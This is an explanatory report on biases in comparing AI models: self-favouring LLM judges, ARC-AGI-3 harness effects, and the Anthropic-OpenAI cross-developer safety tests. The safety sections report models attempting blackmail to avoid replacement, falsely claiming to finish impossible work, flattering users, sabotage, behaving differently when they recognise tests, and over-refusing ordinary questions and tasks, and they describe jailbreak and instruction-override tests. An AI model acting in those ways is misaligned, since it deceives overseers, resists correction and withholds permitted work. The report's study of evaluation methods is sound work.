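PPI++ correctly puts Gemma 3 ahead in biology but makes its lead about three times too large, and three of its four intervals lie entirely above the true value. This is probably due to chance. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 led by between 12 and 13 points on the 239 calibration questions, and a judge this inaccurate could barely correct for that. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but barely changed the estimates.

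The mathematics results show that sharing one calibration between models can mislead in a close comparison. The two models were practically tied, and J was moderate, between 0.40 and 0.67. J did not differ significantly between the models for either judge, so an evaluator might reasonably have used one calibration for both. Doing so nearly doubled the false lead that Mistral Large gave Qwen. PPI++ put the models within a point of each other.

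A judge can measure the gap between two models correctly even when it grades both inaccurately. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the models at 72.3% and 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the measured gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the measured gap was −4.0 points, although that reversal was not statistically significant.

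### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can be one of the models being compared, or closely related to one. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the rates at which they chose their own added up to more than 100%, the total expected if both judged by the same standard. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy.

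Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better the models became at this, the more they preferred those summaries. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their name, even when the researchers had swapped the names. However, reversing the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

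Current models still show self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. They subtracted the rank each model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, Sol ranked its own answers between first and second place, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

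The judges in the main experiment did not know who wrote each answer. Showing them the names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions, so they were probably responding to style or content. Style can distort a comparison even if neither model is the judge. In the same experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, which would help the wordier of two equally good models.

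Other recent tests disagree about which judges favour themselves. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, uses a formula that allows for a judge's general strictness:

(judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (the same difference according to the other judges)

GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. xAI's Grok 4.5 favoured itself by 0.11 points.

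The results can mislead without that allowance. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, reports that Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than GPT-5 and Claude did, while GPT-5 and Claude were each 0.12 points harsher on their own. But Gemini was the most lenient judge in general, averaging about 0.7 points above the other two, so most of the 0.99 points came from its general leniency. Claude was about 0.6 points stricter than the others in general but only 0.12 points stricter on its own replies, which counts as favouring itself under the K-Bench formula.

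*Remembered as Brief* (2026) contains a counterexample. A GPT-5.6 judge and a Qwen judge checked whether answers included critical information. The GPT-5.6 judge was stricter on every model tested, and by the widest margin on a model from its own family.

### Whether the preference is deserved

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Ansari and colleagues partly account for this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks seven other AI judges give the same answer, so a strong model isn't counted as biased just because it writes well. But doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol might be right about some that the other judges underrate.

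Tasks with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models choose between their own answers and those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Strong models preferred their own answers more often than weak ones did, and this preference was mostly justified. On the MATH500 test, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But it usually missed its own mistakes. When its answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

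Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this as a difference in specificity. Twelve models judged whether answers met individual requirements that a program could check, such as passing a software test. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. This is partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, and zero in the easiest.

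The ratio can exaggerate the practical effect, because a large ratio is easy to reach when the judge's error rate on other models is small. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On a medical benchmark without an objective key, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own failures than on other models' failures.

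Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question whether such results have much to do with who wrote the answer. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. They therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control.

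The size of the remainder varies. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, 23 of the original 65 percentage points remained. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the two news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used, none remained, and both models chose the replacement summaries more often than their own. GPT-5 judged which summary was worse in the news test, so its own preferences may have affected the result.

The control changes the explanation but does not make the judge fair. Suppose the judge and model X each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 10 of their 20 mistakes are on the same questions. The judge passes 95% of correct answers. It catches 95% of wrong answers to questions it can answer, but only 40% of wrong answers to questions it cannot. All 20 of its own mistakes are on questions it cannot answer, so it passes 12 of them and scores itself 88%. It passes about 6.5 of X's mistakes and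 gives X 82.5%. The judge therefore gives itself a 5.5-point lead over an equally accurate model, even though it treats any two wrong answers to the same question alike.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

The same advantage should go to any model that fails where the judge fails, including models from other companies. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement will not do, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, *CAPA* (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), is

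κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average over all questions of

Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

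where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options. It is the agreement of two models with the same accuracy whose mistakes are unrelated. CAPA is 0 for such a pair, positive if the models agree more than that, and at most 1.

For example, suppose two models always answer with complete certainty, each is right on 60% of four-option questions, and both are right on 45%. On another 20% they choose the same wrong option. The observed agreement is 0.65, and the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41, so CAPA is 0.40. If the second model judged the first by marking every answer that matches its own as correct, it would give the first model a score of 65%, compared with 41% for an equally accurate model whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

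Real judges' scores follow the same pattern, even though they do more than match answers. Goel and colleagues used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that can also be answered without the options. They calculated CAPA from 39 models' multiple-choice answers, then had nine judges mark the models' open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judges' scores and CAPA had an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because weak models resemble strong judges less. With accuracy held constant, the correlation for each judge was significant and between 0.35 and 0.65.

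In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B gave scores of 71% to the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% to Llama 3.1 70B, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. The judge's ranking is probably wrong, but multiple-choice accuracy can differ from accuracy on open answers. The study also does not prove that shared mistakes cause the higher scores. Models that make similar mistakes may also write similarly, and Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

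*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines judges that use their own answers as the answer key. Among 71 models on MMLU, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. When such a judge's own answer is wrong, it always marks the correct answer wrong. If model A correctly answers questions that both model B and the judge get wrong, the judge therefore counts A's answers as errors, and the comparison misses A's advantage.

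Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. This does not necessarily make comparisons more biased, because if A and B share the judge's mistakes to the same extent, J is low for both and the measured gap between them shrinks without changing sign. The judge may rank them in the wrong order if one shares more of its mistakes than the other does.

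Using an outside judge therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one automated judge of a different kind. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, majority votes among five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Kim and colleagues advise measuring error rates against known answers for every pair of judge and model, which would include Claude when it grades other developers' models in safety tests.

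## The same test setup for both models, or the best setup for each: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, needs no judge because a program counts the actions a model takes to finish each level. The score still depends heavily on the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and limits through which the model plays. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Astra is therefore 21 points ahead of Claude when it uses the adapted harness and Claude uses the standard one, but about 9 points behind when both use the standard harness.

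### The games and the score

At each step, the model receives a 64×64 grid of numbers that stand for colours, and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting and watching what changes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

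The score compares the model's actions with that baseline. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline, with no extra credit for beating it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games. ARC Prize also keeps a semi-private set of harder games.

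### What each harness lets a model remember

A model that learns a game's rules by trial and error has to remember what it has tried. OpenAI looked into this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. The model reasons privately before each action, and the official harness deleted that reasoning right after the action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Since each grid has 4,096 cells, the model could see at most about 42 past grids.

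OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarised old messages instead of deleting them (*compaction*). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each model's developer has designed, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

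| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

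The gain from the adapted harness ranges from 36 to 81 points for a single model, so nobody can predict another model's adapted score by adding a fixed amount to its standard score. In particular, Astra's gain cannot be added to Claude's standard score to estimate Claude's adapted score.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that does not reason privately does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, scores in this harness depend partly on how much of its thinking a model writes down, and two models equally good at the puzzles could score differently.

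### Whether Claude has an adapted score

A comparable run for Claude probably exists. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, without naming the harness. Fable's figure is far above its standard score of 79%, and the entry for GPT-6 in the same column, 99.95%, matches that model's score in the Provider Adapter harness. If Fable's 97.72% also comes from an adapted harness, the comparison looks like this:

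| Harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 79% | Claude by 8.7 points |
| Provider Adapter | 100% | 97.7% | Astra by 2.3 points |

Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the harness. Claude leads in the first row, where a model has to write down everything it will need later. This lead doesn't show that Claude is better at working out the games, because the memory restriction lowers Astra's score by about 30 points and Claude's by about 19.

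Astra's lead in the second row is weak evidence as well. GPT-6 Astra's adapted scores varied by 3.2 points between effort levels, and high effort beat maximum effort, so a gap of 2.3 points between two models could easily be chance. The scores are also near 100%, where two models could differ greatly in efficiency and still score about the same. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, but matching the baseline would have earned it the same credit on most levels.

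The column on the results page also mixes harnesses. GPT-5.6's score of 7.78%, from July, comes from the official harness of the time, while GPT-6's 99.95%, from September, comes from the adapted one. The column shows a gain of 92 points in two months, but GPT-6 Astra's best Standard score was 55 points above GPT-5.6's.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake in its title. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, even on the easier public games. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder set with the same two features, so much of the improvement must have come from the model.

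### The case for identical conditions

ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because they measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the equipment its developer built for it. A model can rank first with one harness and second with the other without either measurement being wrong.

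The foundation originally allowed only the first kind of test on its official leaderboard. The Decoder reports that it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who had built a system around it. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game, evidently because the handmade strategies did not carry over. If one model has a harness like this and its rival does not, the difference between their scores mostly reflects the engineers' work.

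Using the same harness for both models avoids disputes about which one had more help, but the harness may still suit one model better. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning is unfamiliar to them, just as a multiple-choice format is unfamiliar to a model with little training on it. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra confirm that memory has a large effect.

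The original conditions may also not have been identical. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Claude's. If it did, the harness gave Claude an advantage even though ARC Prize used the same procedure for both models.

Identical prompts can cause similar trouble. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation updated its system prompt after GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models. The foundation caught this problem because it was testing several model families. A team that develops a harness on one model will fix whatever confuses that model, such as an ambiguous instruction or a strict rule about how to format an action, but won't see what confuses the others. The finished harness may therefore favour that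 model even if it contains nothing specific to any company.

### The case for the best setup

People who use a commercial model normally have its memory features switched on, so testing both models without those features may be of little use to someone choosing between two products. OpenAI therefore recommends evaluations that match the settings in its own products.

It is hard to decide how elaborate the harness should be. For *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a much more elaborate one called Schema. It has the model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They ran models from two companies with Schema. The table compares the models' scores on the public games with those from the other harnesses.

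| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | |
| Schema | 95.4% | 99.0%, with help from Fable 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises sevenfold without any change to the model. The order of the two companies also reverses, but that comparison is uneven. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. GPT-5.6 Sol's second run used the same model at higher effort, while Opus 4.8's used a different model, Claude Fable 5, so Claude's 3.6-point lead could come from Fable 5. Keeping the better of two runs also raises both scores. If a model fully solves a game on half of its attempts and otherwise scores zero, its average on that game is 50% with one attempt and 75% with the better of two.

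Schema also does some of the work that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. One of the four abilities ARC Prize lists is turning observations into a general model of the game, and Schema's instructions tell the model to do that. GPT-6 Astra did something similar with less direction in another harness, which let it run its own code. It wrote parsers, planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats the results from that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A high score with Schema shows that a skilled team can get a model to solve the games, but not that the model would know how to approach them by itself.

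Even with its developer's own memory features, a model may score well below what it could achieve. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The 99.95% is also higher than the 97.72% on the results page for Fable 5.2, a newer and more expensive class of Claude model. The two scores may come from different sets of games, but it would be rash to assume that 97.72% is the best Fable 5.2 can do.

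### Equal tuning effort

If each model gets its own setup, a fair comparison requires evaluators to try equally hard to find the best one for each. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. Testing GPT-6 Astra only at high effort would have lowered its best Standard score from 62.7% to 54.8%. Nobody knows how much the restriction lowered Opus 5's score.

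Trying more settings and reporting the best one also makes a model look better by luck. GPT-6 Astra's six adapted scores average 98.3%, and the best is 99.9%. If the differences between them are mostly noise, another model of equal ability that ran once would score about 1.6 points lower on average.

Giving both models the same budget can still favour one of them. With a limit of $20,000 per run, GPT-6 Astra could have completed four of its six runs in the Provider Adapter harness but none in the Standard one. On games that it solved in both, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A spending limit therefore penalises a model more in a harness that makes it repeat its reasoning, and it penalises models with higher prices in any harness. A limit on actions would avoid both effects, but it would ignore costs that matter to a buyer.

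The right budget depends on the purpose, but evaluators can fix the rules before they start. They can give both models the same number of engineering hours, trial runs and practice games, choose each model's settings on the practice games, and run the final test once on games that neither team has seen. If one team spends a week on its harness and the other spends an afternoon, evaluators should not present the scores side by side as the best each model can do.

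Running each model in the other's harness as well shows how much the tuning matters. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness developed on A | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Harness developed on B | 72% | 78% | −6 |

Each harness favours the model its builders worked with. If both teams tuned equally hard and gained equally from it, A is about 2 points better, the midpoint of the two results, and the choice of harness shifts the gap by 8 points in either direction. An evaluator who had only the first harness and assumed it was neutral because both models used it would report that A was 10 points better.

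## Safety tests from one developer run on another developer's models

Developers also build safety tests mostly around their own models. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment-related safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results and gave several reasons the tests might have measured one company's models less accurately than the other's.

The exchange covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have since replaced all six. Neither company offered its results as a ranking. OpenAI (2025) explains that differences in access and its deep familiarity with its own models made a fair, exact comparison difficult. It used its existing internal tests with few adjustments. Anthropic, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*,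 wanted to know which harmful actions the models might attempt given the chance, and did not try to estimate how often such chances arise.

Both companies also switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests, so the models were tested without part of their usual protection. If one developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests and another relies more on external filters, this kind of test will make the second developer's product look less safe than it is.

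### OpenAI's tests of Claude

Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores at keeping a password secret, so that test did not distinguish them. On a harder test with conflicting instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each, in which a model could break a promise or falsely claim to have finished impossible work. o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least on average, and the two companies' results were almost the same.

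These tests were probably biased against OpenAI's models. Human testers had found the conflicting instructions by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. OpenAI had also developed almost all of the 13 simulated tasks against its smaller reasoning models. As with benchmarks filtered by one model, a test built from OpenAI's failures should be hardest for OpenAI's models. Claude's small lead on conflicting instructions may come from the choice of messages, and Claude may misbehave more often than OpenAI's models despite the tie on the simulated tasks.

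The bias went the other way on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model. OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and an automatic grader scored how harmful each answer was. Claude did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. But after reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI attributed most of this gap to the grader, which often failed answers that steered the user towards something harmless without refusing outright. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, while Opus 4 listed only lawful ways to choose tenants and failed. The grader made such errors on every model, but more often on Claude.

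The way OpenAI calculated the score makes these errors more important. Its measure, *Goodness@0.1*, averages

1 − harmfulness

over the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Suppose two models safely handle all 1,200 attempts, but the grader wrongly gives the maximum harmfulness to 2% of one model's answers and 6% of the other's. The worst tenth contains 120 attempts, of which 24 are errors for the first model and 72 for the second. Their scores are 0.80 and 0.40. A difference of four points in the grader's false-alarm rate has become a difference of 40 points, because the measure selects the answers on which the grader is most likely to have made a mistake.

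Another difficulty came from a feature that only OpenAI offers. OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to persuade it to reveal the answer. OpenAI's models accept such rules in a separate "developer message", and with one, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the feature out of the comparison. This gave the models the same conditions but tested OpenAI's without a protection that its customers can use.

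### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on automated exploration. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns at a time. Anthropic also used scenarios its researchers had built by hand. o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with crimes such as making drugs or weapons. All the models sometimes flattered users, and all of them would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong reason.

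Most tests gave the models their tools in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged its reasoning models. Some tests also supplied the opening of a model's answer, a feature that OpenAI does not offer to outside users. Anthropic left out another model, o3-pro, because its interface did not suit Anthropic's tools. Claude did much of the summarising and scoring, so any preference for behaviour like its own could have affected the results.

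A disadvantage in a safety test can make a model look safer, because a model that struggles with its tools may fail to complete a harmful action that it would otherwise have carried out. o3's good results despite a disadvantage therefore don't necessarily mean that it is even safer than it looked. General ability also affects the results of sabotage tests. Claude had the highest success rates on SHADE-Arena, which tests subtle sabotage, mainly because it was better at agentic tasks in general. After adjusting for general ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

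Suppose model A completes 60% of ordinary tasks and 30% when it also has to sabotage them unnoticed, while model B completes 30% and 20%. A succeeds at sabotage more often, but B keeps two thirds of its ordinary success rate and A keeps only half. The sabotage success rate is more relevant to how much damage a model could do, and the fraction retained is more relevant to whether it is unusually good at sabotage for its general ability.

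### Refusing and answering wrongly

OpenAI also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's nearly always tried. The table uses OpenAI's results from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, which may come from different runs, and a GPT-4.1 score from *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*.

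| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | up to 58% | few |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 (estimate) | 19% | 16% | 65% |

The estimate for Opus 4 is based on the 35.5% of questions it attempted in the revised version of the test and on OpenAI's finding that its ratio of correct to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. OpenAI puts the Claude models' refusals at up to 70%. A model with o3's ratio that refused 70% of the questions would answer about 16% of all questions correctly and 14% wrongly.

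o3 wins easily on the share of correct answers, and Opus 4 wins easily on the share of wrong ones. If only attempted questions count, they tie. To combine the two rates into one score, an evaluator has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. If it costs *k* times as much as a correct answer earns, the score is

correct − k × wrong = a × (r − k(1 − r))

where *a* is the share of questions the model attempts and *r* is its accuracy on them. With *r* at 54% for both models, the bracket is positive if *k* is below 1.17 and negative if it is above. When *k* is 1, o3 scores 8 points and Opus 4 scores 3. When *k* is 3, o3 scores −84 and Opus 4 scores −30. The ranking reverses although neither model's answers have changed. A score that counts only correct answers sets *k* to zero, which treats an invented fact and an admission of ignorance as equally bad.

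Comparing only the rates of wrong answers can be just as misleading. On questions about music, Opus 4 declined 62% and got half of the rest right, so it answered 19% correctly and 19% wrongly. Sonnet 4 declined 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, so it answered about 5% correctly and 14% wrongly. Sonnet 4 gave fewer wrong answers only because it answered fewer questions, and the answers it did give were half as likely to be right.

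Web access and scoring rules also affect the results. OpenAI suggests that its models may do badly without the web because they were trained on the assumption that they could search it. With browsing, the questions are almost trivial for current models. A second test, on facts about real people, counted a whole answer as wrong if it contained a single error. If a model gets each fact right 95% of the time, an answer with three facts has an 86% chance of passing and one with ten facts has a 60% chance, so this rule penalises models that write more.

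A high refusal rate on one test does not show that a model is more cautious in general. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4%, while Sonnet 4's was below 1%. Someone who saw only that result would have concluded that o3, not Sonnet 4, refuses too much. Reporting correct answers, errors and refusals separately for each kind of question avoids this mistake. OpenAI already reports accuracy and hallucination rates separately for o3 and o4-mini.

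### When a model recognises the test

In some of OpenAI's simulated tasks, Opus 4 and o3 wrote in their private reasoning that the situation might be a test. This is *evaluation awareness*, and it can bias a comparison if one model recognises tests more often than the other. The reported rate of misbehaviour is

m(1 − q) + tq

where *m* is the rate when the model takes a case for real, *t* is the rate when it recognises a test, and *q* is the share of tests it recognises.

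Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 10% of cases they believe are real and never in cases they recognise as tests. If A recognises 20% of the tests and B recognises 90%, the audit would measure misbehaviour rates of 8% for A and 1% for B, although they would behave equally badly in real use. With 100 scenarios, the audit would almost certainly find at least one case of misbehaviour by A, but it would have a 37% chance of finding none by B.

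Awareness can also make a model look worse. If B treated recognised tests as harmless fiction and misbehaved in 30% of them, the measured rate would be 28%. The bias depends on both *q* and *t*, and each can differ between models.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* provides experimental evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Inserting sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" into models' reasoning and removing such sentences each changed how often the models took covert actions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since models might be more suspicious in scenarios where they also behave differently for other reasons.

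Correcting for awareness requires knowing *q*, which is hard to estimate. One approach is to count how often a model remarks that it may be in a test. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticises Anthropic for relying on such counts in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic had counted these remarks in only one of its evaluations, and a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. If B remarks on only half of the tests it recognises, an auditor would estimate *q* at 45% and correct B's rate from 1% to 1.8%, still far below the true 10%.

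The count of remarks may also be more accurate for one model than another. OpenAI found o3's reasoning easier to interpret than Opus 4's in its simulated tasks, so equal counts would not imply that the models were equally aware of being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* says the field is unprepared for models that recognise evaluations and whose reasoning people cannot read.

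*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. To test its realism, the researchers took summaries of tasks that staff had really given to a coding agent, ran them in the simulation, and asked the models to tell the resulting records from the real ones. The models could not do so reliably, so they could no longer recognise a test from the setting alone.

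However, the models could still reliably tell AISI's safety scenarios from ordinary work. A more realistic simulation therefore solves only part of the problem, because the task alone can reveal that it is a test. The result is a limited measure of *q* for two reasons. First, the models were asked to look for signs of a test, which they might not do otherwise. Second, the ordinary work was harmless, so the models may have picked up on the difference in subject and might also have mistaken a real request of the same sensitive kind for a test.

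AISI found no sabotage of safety research by any of the three models, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to work on certain tasks. A refusal removes an opportunity for sabotage, so finding no sabotage is weaker evidence for a model that refuses more often. Finding no cases in 100 scenarios rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence if the model completes them all, but the limit rises to about 6% if it refuses half.

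In March 2026, Anthropic published work on a "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell records of an automated audit from records of real use. Reporting the rate separately for each pair of auditor and tested model would show whether the same audit looks more artificial with one model than with another.

### Why fixed lists miss a new model's own behaviour

Test designers usually learn what to look for from the failures of earlier models, and developers then train new models to avoid those failures. Even perfectly realistic tests are therefore better at checking whether a known problem has returned than at finding a new one.

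Suppose models A and B each have 30 unwanted behaviours, 15 of which they share. Testers who have studied only A write 20 tests, 10 for shared behaviours and 10 for behaviours that only A has. A fails all 20 and B fails 10, so B looks twice as safe, but none of the tests cover the 15 behaviours that only B has. If B's developer writes tests in the same way, A will look twice as safe. This is a good reason for companies to exchange tests, since the two sets together cover both models equally.

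The real exchange matched this example only in part. On Anthropic's tests, o3 did better than Opus 4, as the example predicts, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than Claude. The differences between individual models were probably larger than any disadvantage a model had from being tested by its own developer. The exchange also widened what each company looked for. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour as valuable because they covered areas outside OpenAI's own priorities.

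Later results show how a well-known test can stop distinguishing between some models. *Agentic misalignment* tests, which Anthropic popularized in 2025, check whether a model acting as an agent will harm people to reach a goal or avoid replacement. *From 8B to frontier* reports on 22 models in scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models misbehaved in 0–1% of cases under every set of instructions, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached 100% on murder. The tests still separate DeepSeek from these five models, but no longer separate OpenAI's models from Anthropic's.

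*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models from several developers: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. The near-zero scores may well reflect real improvement on the original scenarios, although developers have also had time to train on similar ones. Either way, the scores are weak evidence about behaviour outside those scenarios.

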